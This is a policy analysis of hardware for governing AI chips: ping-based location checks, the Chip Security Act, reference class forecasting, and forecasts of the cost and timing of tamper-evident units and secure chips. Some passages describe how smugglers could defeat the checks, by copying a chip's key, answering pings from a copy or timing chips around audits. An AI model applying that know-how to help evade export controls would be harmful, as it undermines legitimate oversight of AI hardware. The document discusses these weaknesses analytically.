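A correct location also doesn't show who is using a chip or for what purpose. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving a US company's regional customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A ping gives the same result in both cases. The Commerce Department is trying to close this gap by other means. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that in November 2026 the department issued a rule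 that restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. A location check cannot show whether a data centre is following the parts of the rule that concern its remote customers.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in both chambers in May 2025. The original Senate text gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on exported advanced chips. By July, the House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) had extended this to one year. It also required chips to be "secured by" a security mechanism rather than "outfitted with" one, which leaves more room for methods outside the chip.

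The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised Chip Security Act with support from both parties on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reports a 42–0 vote, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote.

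*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the deadlines in the committee's text with those in the 2025 version. Rehman has no legal training but quotes the main passages in full. The last column below assumes that the bill becomes law in December 2026.

| Step | May 2025 | March 2026 | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a basic security mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
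| Require reports of failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Require stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if judged appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

One year is a reasonable time to allow for setting up a basic location check. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a range of methods that governments could put in place in about that time.

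The committee's text is also much weaker than a requirement to make every chip support location checks by ping. It defines a security mechanism as anything in software, firmware or hardware, or a physical measure such as "periodic on-site audits". Commerce chooses among these and need require only one. The mechanism has to work only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law. This wording avoids the mistake of the container-scanning mandate, which set a deadline for something ports could not do, but it also lets Commerce meet its own deadline with audits alone.

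Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. If an owner knows when inspectors are coming, it can bring chips back for the visit or hide evidence of where they went. The bill also allows, but doesn't require, Commerce to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Without that record, an investigator who finds that a chip isn't reporting its location may not know whom to contact.

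The requirement would apply when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It would therefore not cover chips that stay with their current owners abroad or chips already smuggled into China.

A failed check would lead to a report rather than disable the chip, which makes false alarms much less harmful. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area.

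By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed separate versions of the annual defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In November, senators were considering adding three chip-security bills to it, including the Chip Security Act. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for including a group of bills that restrict chip sales to China (Politico, cited in Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Negotiators had not yet released a final text, so the deadlines could still change.

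### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately said chip tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes Foster describing the company's reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this".

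Foster's account is weak evidence on its own. He wants the bill to pass, and he said Nvidia's representatives "never put anything in writing". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the story. The trade association also has an interest in the outcome, since its members would have to do the work and might lose sales.

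Nvidia's actions are better evidence. Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025 and had made it generally available for free by May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Southeast Asian cloud companies had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. By the time Nvidia made the tool compulsory for foreign neoclouds in November, it covered more than 100,000 chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the system estimates location from server data and communication delays, so it seems to use at least part of the ping method.

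Location checks therefore seem feasible, but they are untested against smugglers. Most customers who used Fleet Intelligence up to November had chosen to, whereas a smuggler would not install it or would try to fool it. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. Foster and the trade association may both be partly right, since Nvidia can probably make its chips answer a ping without knowing how many smugglers this would catch.

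The tool's reach is also limited. Voltgrid News says that Nvidia has given no start date for the new requirement, no list of the chips it covers and no penalty for companies that refuse. The system relies on signed reports, which are said to work only on Blackwell chips and the later Vera Rubin generation, not on the H100 or other older chips. 100,000 is also less than a quarter of the number of chips that smugglers may have taken into China in two years. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate on 3 December that people were still smuggling computers containing the company's chips.

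Some critics fear that the checks would make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares them to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip promoted by the US government in the 1990s that gave the government a way to read users' messages. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the design, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip. The comparison is strained, because a chip can sign a reply to a ping without giving anyone access to its data. Still, any new code that handles a secret key may contain bugs, and a rushed deadline would make them more likely.

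### Which parts are new?

Location verification combines parts of very different maturity:

| Part | Experience so far | First-of-a-kind? |
|---|---|---|
| Software that answers the ping | Nvidia's tool covers more than 100,000 chips | No |
| Network of trusted servers | The equipment is ordinary, but regulators have little experience of relying on it | Only in its use |
| Protection of the chip's key | Researchers have extracted similar keys from other processors | Yes, if the owner is hostile |
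| Use across hundreds of thousands of chips | Cooperative customers only | Yes, if owners are unwilling |

Setting up the server network is mainly an organisational problem. Someone has to place servers near data centres in dozens of countries and secure them against people who might tamper with their clocks. Cloud companies already have buildings in many of these places, so a regulator could rent space from them, but it might not want to depend on a company whose own chips it was checking.

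Large-scale use raises problems that a trial with willing customers won't reveal. Some data centres keep their AI servers off the public internet for good security reasons and would have to open a channel for the pings. Chips also change hands, and an out-of-date register would make a legitimate sale look like a diversion.

These problems are smaller than those a guarantee processor would face, and most of them can be fixed in software after launch. Key protection is the exception, because if smugglers learn to extract the keys from one generation of chips, the fix may have to wait for the next generation.

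### What would a shortfall look like?

Location checks are unusual among governance mechanisms because outsiders could measure most of their failures within a year or two of launch.

| Measure | Sign of a shortfall |
|---|---|
| Date | Commerce misses its one-year deadline or meets it only with audits |
| Cost | The basic scheme costs several times the $1 million that IAPS estimated |
| Coverage | A large share of newly exported chips cannot answer a ping |
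| Precision | Honest chips often reply too slowly to rule out China |
| Key security | A test team copies a key and passes the check from another country |
| Follow-up | Leads pile up faster than investigators can pursue them |
| Detection | Smuggled chips turn out to have passed their most recent check |

Location checks can sometimes detect a copied key. If the same key answers within ten milliseconds from both Singapore and Dubai, which are almost 6,000 kilometres apart, at least one reply must come from a copy. But a careful smuggler would avoid detection by taking the real chip offline and answering every check with the copy.

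The best test of detection is to check the records of smuggled chips that investigators found by other means, such as a tip or a customs search. The test must exclude chips that the pings exposed, since those failed the check by definition. If investigators found 60 smuggled chips by other means and none had passed its latest check, the true share that slip through would probably be below 5 percent. That estimate holds only if the 60 came from many different smugglers, because a single gang's shipment would show only how well the checks work against that gang.

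A fall in the number of alarms would be much harder to interpret, because it could mean either that smugglers had given up or that they had learned to copy the keys.

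## Which past projects are the right comparison?

Forecasters can turn records like these into a prediction with reference class forecasting, the formal version of the outside view. Park (2021) describes three steps in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*. The forecaster picks a group of similar past projects, measures how far their results differed from their estimates, and decides where the new project belongs in that range.

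Suppose ten comparable projects cost 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0, 2.6 and 4.0 times their estimates. Five cost no more than 1.3 times their estimates, and eight no more than 2.0 times. If engineers estimate that a new device will cost $50 million, a budget of $65 million (the P50, an uplift of 30 percent) gives an even chance of covering the cost, and a budget of $100 million (the P80, an uplift of 100 percent) gives an 80 percent chance.

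Kahneman and Tversky proposed the idea in 1979, based on limited laboratory experiments. Flyvbjerg and colleagues later collected data on real transport projects and turned the idea into a working method. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes the method's first practical use, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. For rail projects, Flyvbjerg's data implied an uplift of 40 percent for a P50 budget and 68 percent for a P90. The British government made the method compulsory for major projects in 2003. The American Planning Association endorsed it two years later, but it did not come into wide use in the United States.

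### Did it improve forecasts?

Park used that difference between the two countries as a test, comparing large transport projects that governments approved after 2003 and finished before 2019.

| | UK, with the method | US, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 39 | 68 |
| Intended chance of staying within budget | 50% | 70% |
| Share that stayed within budget | 62% | 53% |
| Mean overrun | 5% | 8% |
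| Worst overrun | 176% | 127% |

The British result is about what a good P50 forecast should produce, since 24 successes out of 39 could easily happen by chance if the true rate were 50 percent. The American shortfall is too large to be due to chance.

British estimates also seem to have improved over time. A government study had found a mean overrun of 38 percent on 50 large public projects before the change, compared with Park's 5 percent afterwards. Overruns can shrink because budgets are larger, even if projects cost just as much. A road that costs £138 million exceeds a £100 million budget by 38 percent, but a £131 million budget by only 5 percent. That is still an improvement for a forecaster, whose aim is an accurate budget.

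The before-and-after comparison is rough because the earlier study covered public procurement in general, whereas Park covered only transport. Park's sample also leaves out cancelled projects and any still under construction in 2019, which probably include some of the worst.

The method corrected the average without making individual projects much more predictable. The British overruns still had a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points. A government that buys hundreds of roads can tolerate this variation because the good and bad results partly cancel out, but a treaty might depend on a single device.

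Evidence from other fields mostly favours reference class forecasting. *Reference class forecasting*, a 2025 review by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, covered 61 studies. The method improved cost forecasts for 420 building projects in Turkey and did best before the detailed design stage. This is encouraging for governance hardware, because its designs are still vague. But Iceland's road agency had little to gain because its estimates were already good, and a long study of a Danish megaproject found no improvement. Another study applied the method to 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank and found that it would have stopped some bad projects, but also some worthwhile ones.

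### The reference class problem

Every project belongs to many classes. A guarantee processor is a chip, a security product, a government programme and first-of-a-kind engineering. If its designers quote $50 million, a forecast based on the median IT project would be $50 million, while one based on RAND's research-stage estimates would be about $125 million. The choice of class affects this forecast more than any statistical refinement would.

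A broad class of past projects provides plenty of data, but much of it comes from projects that have little in common with the new one. Narrowing the class makes it more relevant but may leave only a handful of cases. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a study of 52 projects in which forecasts became more accurate as the class became more specific, but also less reliable, because fewer projects remained.

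A handful of cases can reveal little about how badly a new project might turn out. If a new project comes from the same pool as five earlier ones, it has a one in six chance of turning out worse than all of them. With 39 earlier projects, the chance is one in 40. The five monitoring programmes are not a random sample, and even if they were, they could support only a very rough P80.

The choice also leaves room for bias. A supporter of guarantee processors could point to the Xbox One, and a critic to the cancelled radiation monitors. One safeguard is to start with a large pool of projects and set the criteria for similarity before looking at the outcomes. That is no longer possible here because the outcomes are already known, so the reasons for each choice need to be explicit enough for others to dispute.

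Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so designers of these plants also lack past projects of the same kind for comparison. Brown, Lux and Cowan, whose work Cantarelli and colleagues review, recommend comparing fusion plants with other kinds of projects that are equally new and complex. That approach is sensible for governance hardware too, but it doesn't account for opponents who try to defeat the hardware.

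### Scoring the records on six features

The scores below are rough judgments, from 0 (little or none) to 2 (a lot). For new technology, 1 means one essential new part and 2 means several. For the opponent, 1 means criminals, hobbyists or academics, and 2 means a state. "Outside approval" covers both certification and the trust of a rival government.

| Governance device | New technology | Opponent | Mass production | Fixable by update | Outside approval | Commercial demand |
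|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Network taps | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Guarantee processor | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Off-switches in new chips | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The next table scores the past records in the same way. The last column is the sum of each record's differences from the guarantee processor, so a low number means a close match.

| Past record | New technology | Opponent | Mass production | Fixable by update | Outside approval | Commercial demand | Difference |
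|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US weapons | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Test-ban network | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Radiation monitors | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| German smart-meter gateways | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Warhead inspection devices | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Container scanning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Positive train control | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
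| Secure enclaves | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Commercial chips | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Process plants | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| IT projects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Government programmes score closest to the guarantee processor, mainly because they also had little commercial demand and needed another party's approval. Changing any one score by a point would reorder the middle of the table but would not move IT projects or process plants near the top.

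For location checks, the same calculation gives a difference of 2 for secure enclaves, 3 for smart-meter gateways and 4 for IT projects. Warhead inspection devices are the worst match, with a difference of 9. Using a single reference class for all governance hardware would therefore be a mistake.

Using the record with the lowest total for every forecast would also be a mistake. The total weights all six features equally, but a feature may affect one quantity and barely affect another. For example, process plants had no opponent, so their record is useless for predicting security failures. The lack of an opponent matters much less for predicting cost, which Merrow and colleagues could explain mostly by new technology, vague plans and complexity.

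### Which record should guide which forecast?

The process plants RAND studied are the best guide to the cost of a guarantee processor, even though they are a poor match overall. They involved about as much new technology, and RAND recorded estimates from the research stage, where the guarantee processor is now. Weapons resemble the processor more closely, but GAO's annual figures do not compare final costs with first estimates. The process plants may give too low a figure because nobody was trying to break them, while a security team that finds a serious flaw in the processor can force an expensive redesign.

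IT projects are a better guide to the cost of location checks, which are mostly software that already exists. The median cost overrun for IT projects suggests that a typical scheme would cost close to its budget, although a few would cost many times more.

Forecasting dates requires the track records of several past projects because different steps cause delay. The Pentagon's fast track is the best available guide to how long immature security hardware takes to develop. Chip surveys cover respins, the German gateways cover certification, and positive train control covers installation on someone else's equipment. The test-ban network and the warhead devices are the only cases in which rival states had to accept the result.

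Only past projects that faced an active opponent are much use for forecasting performance, since a plant's lost output is no guide to the risk that someone copies a signing key. Secure enclaves rank eighth overall but are the closest match for performance, because they do the same job and skilled people have spent years attacking them. The radiation monitors provide the best evidence of how serious a problem false alarms can be.

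| Device | Cost | Date | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | IT projects | IT projects; train control for reaching all owners | Enclaves for stolen keys; radiation monitors for false alarms |
| Network taps | Process plants with little new technology | Train control | Radiation monitors; warhead devices for mutual trust |
| Guarantee processor | Process plants at the research stage | Pentagon fast track, then smart-meter gateways | Enclaves |
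| Off-switches in new chips | Process plants at an early stage | Chip surveys, then the time to replace old chips | Enclaves |

None of the records in the table covers a project with several new technologies, a hostile state that owns the machine, and production in the hundreds of thousands. Forecasts for the guarantee processor should therefore have a wider range than the data from any one class of project suggest.

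### Has AI made the old data obsolete?

The plants RAND studied date from the 1960s and 1970s, and the IT projects finished by 2014. AI can now do much of the work that engineers did on those projects. If it does this work many times faster, a forecaster who relies on the old overruns could be badly wrong.

The best evidence for this objection comes from formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property. Formal verification used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model, Claude, proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

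Mathematics provides a similar example. Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). In 2024, mathematicians had begun a multi-year effort to do the same.

A guarantee processor's firmware handles secret keys, and a single memory error could expose them. If designers could prove that the firmware has no such errors, they would remove a whole class of attacks and might satisfy a certification laboratory sooner. A rival government could also run the proof checker itself instead of trusting the designers.

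But a proof is only as good as the description it starts from. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and modelling the real system correctly. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but a benchmark supports their argument. In it, leading AI models wrote formal descriptions of real software that scored near 100 percent for syntax but only about 46 percent for matching the code. For a treaty device, deciding what to prove would also be a diplomatic problem, because both sides would have to agree on exactly what counts as a training run.

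Claude's proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes to a program running on a simplified model of a computer. They do not rule out bugs elsewhere in the libraries. Proofs about software also would not have stopped a physical attack such as TEE.fail.

There is less evidence of faster chip design. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) says that AI has made formal verification mainstream and mentions a company, Harmonic, that applies it to hardware designs as well as software. Yet in Siemens EDA's 2026 survey, first-silicon success fell again despite wide use of AI tools. AI may have prevented a larger drop as chips grew more complex, but the survey contains no evidence that it has helped chip projects finish on time.

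### What AI can and cannot shorten

AI can greatly speed up some steps in building a governance device, but others take a minimum time no matter how good the software is. The ratings here are judgments about the next few years.

| Step | Likely time saved by AI |
|---|---|
| Writing firmware and analysis software | Large |
| Designing circuits and simulating them | Large |
| Proving that the code is secure | Large |
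| Agreeing on what the device must measure | Small |
| Manufacturing the chips | Small, apart from fewer respins |
| Attacking sample devices in a laboratory | Some in planning, little in the physical work |
| Certification | Some in paperwork, little in physical tests |
| Installing devices or replacing old chips | Small |
| Negotiating and inspecting with a rival state | Small |

If a fraction *f* of a plan lasting *T* years becomes *s* times faster, and the steps follow one another, the new length is:

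*T* × (*f*/*s* + 1 − *f*)

Suppose design takes half of a four-year plan and becomes five times faster. The two years of design shrink to 0.4, but the other two years do not change, so the plan still takes 2.4 years. Even if design took no time, the plan would take two years.

The remaining steps can also run late. If they took 1.7 times as long as planned, as positive train control did, they would take 3.4 years and the whole plan would take 3.8. That delay would cancel nearly all the time AI had saved.

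Slow steps like these caused much of the trouble in the government programmes, including the problems with certification in Germany and with the layout of foreign ports. Faster programming would have done little to prevent these problems, so AI undermines these records as a comparison much less than it undermines the data on IT projects.

AI could speed up some parts of a chemical plant project more than others. In RAND's sample, the average lengths of the five main stages add up to 90 months, including 34 for project definition and engineering. If the stages ran one after another and AI made project definition and engineering five times faster, the total would fall to about 63 months. AI could also speed up some of the earlier research, but a pilot plant would still have to run long enough to reveal its faults.

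AI could reduce cost more than it reduces time. In Petrie and Aarne's plan for a retrofitted guarantee processor, the two software projects account for about 38 of the 52 to 92 person-years. If AI sped up software development fivefold, the total would fall to between 22 and 62 person-years. The schedule would shorten by much less if the hardware teams were working in parallel and took longer than the software teams.

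AI might also shorten the physical steps indirectly, since a chip that AI had checked thoroughly might need fewer respins. Ilhan and colleagues suggest that neutral third-party authorities could help rival states verify how chips are made. AI could help such an authority examine a design, but governments would first have to agree to create the authority.

A reasonable compromise is for forecasters to split each plan in two. They can shorten their estimates for design and software work according to recent evidence, and apply the records of past projects unadjusted to manufacturing, testing, installation and negotiation. Reducing the whole forecast by a single "AI factor" would predict too early a date for any device that needs new chips or a rival's approval.

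### AI also finds flaws faster

The same tools help people who want to break a device. HAWK, a candidate for a US digital signature standard, was designed to resist future quantum computers and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not an expert in the field, found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

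For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, and nobody had deployed HAWK. But attestation depends on digital signatures, and a state trying to cheat on a treaty could easily spend $100,000.

HAWK was not an isolated case. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five AI models each broke 65 to 86 percent of the easier schemes in a new benchmark and 6 to 12 full-strength ones. These results don't show that AI can open a sealed enclosure or read a key from a chip's wiring, which still takes laboratory work, but AI could help an attacker decide where to look.

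Defenders can also use these tools, and can do so before manufacturing begins, when flaws are cheap to fix. Once the chips are in use, attackers have the advantage because they can try each new AI model on circuits that nobody can change. According to Anthropic, models went within a year from failing at even the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. A device that engineers finish in 2029 and governments rely on until 2035 would have to withstand several more years of such progress.

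Forecasts based on the record of secure enclaves may be too optimistic, because the median of roughly a year from release to first published break comes mostly from a time when attackers had little help from AI. Better checking before release could lengthen that interval for software flaws, but probably not for flaws that only new attack methods reveal.

Finding a flaw is also faster than fixing it. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Claude Mythos flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. By late May 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed about 91 percent, but the projects had adopted only 97 fixes. Fixes for a treaty device would probably take longer, because a rival government would want to review them.

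## What dates, costs and performance should we expect?

Governments need figures for planning, and the records of past projects are good enough to produce rough ones. The forecasts below are illustrations, not published estimates. Several inputs are judgments because too few governance devices exist to fit a model, and readers can replace any they disagree with.

The forecasts cover location software on existing chips, a tamper-evident unit that technicians retrofit to existing servers, and new chips with built-in protection.

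### A formula for dates

*T* = *m* × exp(*zσ*) × *D* + *R*

- *T* is the number of years from the start of a funded effort until the device is in wide use.
- *D* is the designers' estimate of development time.
- *m* is the median schedule slip. If *m* is 1.5, half of comparable projects take more than one and a half times as long as planned.
- *σ* measures how much slips vary, on a logarithmic scale. If *σ* is 0.5, about two-thirds of projects take between 0.6 and 1.65 times as long as the median project.
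- *z* is 0 for the P50 and 0.84 for the P80.
- *R* is the time it takes to deploy the finished device.

The formula multiplies the designers' estimate instead of adding a fixed delay because a project can finish late by much more than it can finish early. For example, a two-year project can easily finish four years late.

Most designers give a range, so *D* is the geometric mean of its two ends. For new chips, CNAS's range of 18 months to 4 years gives √(1.5 × 4), or 2.45 years. Transformer reports an argument that major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years, which also gives 2.45 years. For fully tamper-proof chips, CNAS's range of 4 to 8 years gives 5.66 years. For both kinds of chip, *R* is the 4 years that CNAS allows for new chips to spread.

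For the retrofit, *D* is 1.73 years, from the designers' range of one to three years. *R* is zero because that range is meant to include installation. For location software, *D* is the one year that the House committee's version of the Chip Security Act would allow. Rehman points out that the bill's deadlines are ceilings, so the Commerce Department would be allowed to move faster. That might be technically feasible, since Petrie told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows its chips already contain the necessary key.

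### How much slip should a forecaster assume?

No dataset covers schedule slip in security hardware, so we have to estimate *m* from other fields. Average slips for software range from about 1.2 to 2.0. Positive train control took 1.7 times as long as planned, and start-up at the process plants RAND studied took 2.0 times as long. The Pentagon's fast track would be a better guide, but most of its immature programmes are unfinished, so their final slips are unknown. A reasonable central value is 1.5, with a low value of 1.2 and a high value of 2.0.

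The best available substitute for *σ* is the spread in cost errors, which is about 0.45 on a logarithmic scale in the earliest estimates collected by Merrow and colleagues. The uncertainty about *m* is roughly 0.26. Combined as independent uncertainties (the root of the sum of their squares), the two give 0.52, or about 0.5. The low choice, 0.35, is close to the spread in RAND's second-earliest estimates. The high choice, 0.65, also allows for the width of the designers' own ranges.

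With the central values, the P50 for new chips that are secure enough to use with inspections is 1.5 × 2.45 + 4, or 7.7 years. For the P80, the development time grows by a further factor of exp(0.84 × 0.5), or 1.52, which brings the total to 9.6 years.

| Device | *D* | *R* | Low (*m* = 1.2, *σ* = 0.35) | Central (*m* = 1.5, *σ* = 0.5) | High (*m* = 2.0, *σ* = 0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location software | 1.0 | 0 | 1.2 / 1.6 | 1.5 / 2.3 | 2.0 / 3.5 |
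| Retrofitted tamper-evident unit | 1.73 | 0 | 2.1 / 2.8 | 2.6 / 4.0 | 3.5 / 6.0 |
| New chips, used with inspections | 2.45 | 4 | 6.9 / 7.9 | 7.7 / 9.6 | 8.9 / 12.5 |
| New chips, fully tamper-proof | 5.66 | 4 | 10.8 / 13.1 | 12.5 / 16.9 | 15.3 / 23.5 |

Each cell gives the P50 and then the P80, in years. The low column suits location software best, because most of the code exists and customers already use it. On that estimate, working checks would probably arrive during 2028 if Congress passes the law in December 2026. The central column suits the hardware better.

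The P50 for new chips used with inspections falls within the 5.5 to 8 years that CNAS's figures add up to, but the P80 is above that range. A government planning only for the typical case could therefore use CNAS's range, provided it treats the upper end as the likely outcome rather than the worst case.

One of the designers' estimates is old enough to check. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that it would take two to four years to develop ping-based location tracking that a hostile owner could not fool. Nvidia had a ping-based tracking tool on general release by May 2026, about 18 months later, but nobody has shown that a hostile owner could not fool it. The release suggests that designers can be too pessimistic, at least about software that a chipmaker wants to build.

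### What if AI speeds up the design work?

The table is based on the pace of past projects, which is too slow for at least the software. If design and software make up half of development time and AI makes them five times faster, development takes 60 percent as long, while deployment takes the same time. The dates below are based on the central values and a funded effort starting in January 2027.

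| Device | Past pace (P50 / P80) | Faster design (P50 / P80) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted tamper-evident unit | 2029 / 2030 | 2028 / 2029 |
| New chips, used with inspections | 2034 / 2036 | 2033 / 2034 |
| New chips, fully tamper-proof | 2039 / 2043 | 2036 / 2038 |

The faster dates are plausible for the retrofit but more speculative for new chips, since AI tools have not yet visibly helped chip projects finish on time. Any date in the 2040s for fully tamper-proof chips is best read as "a long way off", because chips and the way engineers design them will have changed a great deal by then.

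### Which inputs matter most?

Changing one input at a time shows where better information would help. With every input at its central value, the P50 is 2.6 years for the retrofit and 7.7 years for new chips used with inspections.

| Input | Values for retrofit | Retrofit P50 | Values for new chips | New-chip P50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' development time | 1–3 years | 1.5–4.5 | 1.5–4 years | 6.3–10.0 |
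| Median slip | 1.2–2.0 | 2.1–3.5 | 1.2–2.0 | 6.9–8.9 |
| Deployment time | 0–2 years | 2.6–4.6 | 2.7–7.8 years | 6.4–11.5 |
| Wait before funding starts | 0–3 years | 2.6–5.6 | 0–3 years | 7.7–10.7 |

For new chips, deployment matters most. The low estimate of deployment time is the bottom of Petrie and Aarne's range, and the high estimate is double the top, in case the world's computing power grows half as fast as they assumed. A slower AI boom would delay governance that relies on new chips, although it might make that governance less urgent.

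The retrofit forecast depends most on the designers' estimate and the date when funding starts. Scher and Thiergart's report gives several estimates for closely related devices. Besides the one to three years used here, it says that engineers could probably design and test one version of a guarantee processor in under two years, and that the main design would take two to five. Using two to five years instead raises the P50 from 2.6 years to 4.7.

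Scher and Thiergart have "low confidence" in most of their estimates, which assume political will comparable to the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also assume that it would be easy to organise the thousands of people who might have to install the equipment, and they call these assumptions "very optimistic". They say that mass-producing sensors for the world's AI chips could take many months or a couple of years. Adding one year for this is probably more realistic than adding none, and would move the retrofit's P50 to 3.6 years and its P80 to 5.0.

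The designers disagree most about tamper-proof chips. Scher and Thiergart allow one to five years, apparently including installation, while CNAS allows four to eight for development alone. With the same median slip of 1.5, the P50 is 3.4 years on Scher and Thiergart's figures and 12.5 on CNAS's. Refining *m* or *σ* could not resolve this nine-year difference, because it comes from the designers' initial estimates. CNAS's range is safer to plan on, because Scher and Thiergart include enclosures for existing chips, which are easier to make than a chip that protects itself.

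### Linked delays

The formula applies a single slip to all of development, as if every step ran late together. If the steps ran late independently, a long delay in one would often coincide with a short delay in another. The table compares the two cases for new chips used with inspections, assuming four equal, consecutive development steps, each with a median slip of 1.5 and a *σ* of 0.5. The figures for independent delays are approximate.

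| Delays | P50 | P80 | P95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8.0 years | 9.0 years | 10.2 years |
| Fully linked | 7.7 years | 9.6 years | 12.4 years |

The link hardly changes the typical result but adds more than two years to a bad one. Governance hardware is probably closer to the linked case, because an unsettled specification or an unwilling chipmaker would delay the circuit design, firmware, testing and certification.

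Deployment might slip for the same reasons. For example, an unwilling chipmaker could put the new functions in only some of its products and keep selling unprotected chips. If deployment slipped by the same factor as development, the P50 for these chips would rise from 7.7 years to 9.7 and the P80 from 9.6 to 14.7.

Chip generations add another kind of delay that the smooth formula leaves out. A function that misses the deadline for one generation has to wait for the next. If generations are two years apart, a security block that is one month late could reach customers two years late. A retrofit doesn't have this problem unless it needs a matching change to the server.

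### What will it cost?

The right uplift depends on how far the design has advanced. The multipliers below are calculated from RAND's averages and standard deviations, assuming cost errors follow a lognormal distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The middle column gives a rough equivalent for a governance device.

| RAND's stage | Equivalent for a governance device | Multiply estimate by (P50 / P80) |
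|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Today's published designs | 2.3 / 3.3 |
| Before project definition is complete | A prototype, but no final specification | 1.7 / 2.3 |
| End of project definition | A final specification and a known type of server | 1.3 / 1.5 |
| At least 30 percent of engineering done | A detailed design of the final device | 1.2 / 1.4 |

Petrie and Aarne suggest a budget of $10 million to $100 million for developing a full retrofitted system. Applying the research-stage multipliers to the geometric mean of that range, about $32 million, gives a P50 of $71 million and a P80 of $104 million. These figures are less precise than they look, mainly because the suggested range is so wide. The P80 would be $33 million using the low end of the range and $328 million using the high end.

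Staffing estimates help narrow down the development cost. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of the main guarantee-processor design as "medium", meaning that fewer than 200 experts could probably complete the work in a year. If each expert costs $400,000 a year, including equipment, 200 would cost $80 million. Petrie and Aarne's own plan needs 52 to 92 person-years, or $21 million to $37 million at the same rate. A starting estimate of around $32 million is therefore reasonable, and $100 million would probably be enough for a government to fund development.

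It would then have to pay for the devices. The published plans give no price for an installed unit, so we have no base estimate to uplift. The same is true of new chips, because their designers don't estimate the development cost or the extra cost per chip.

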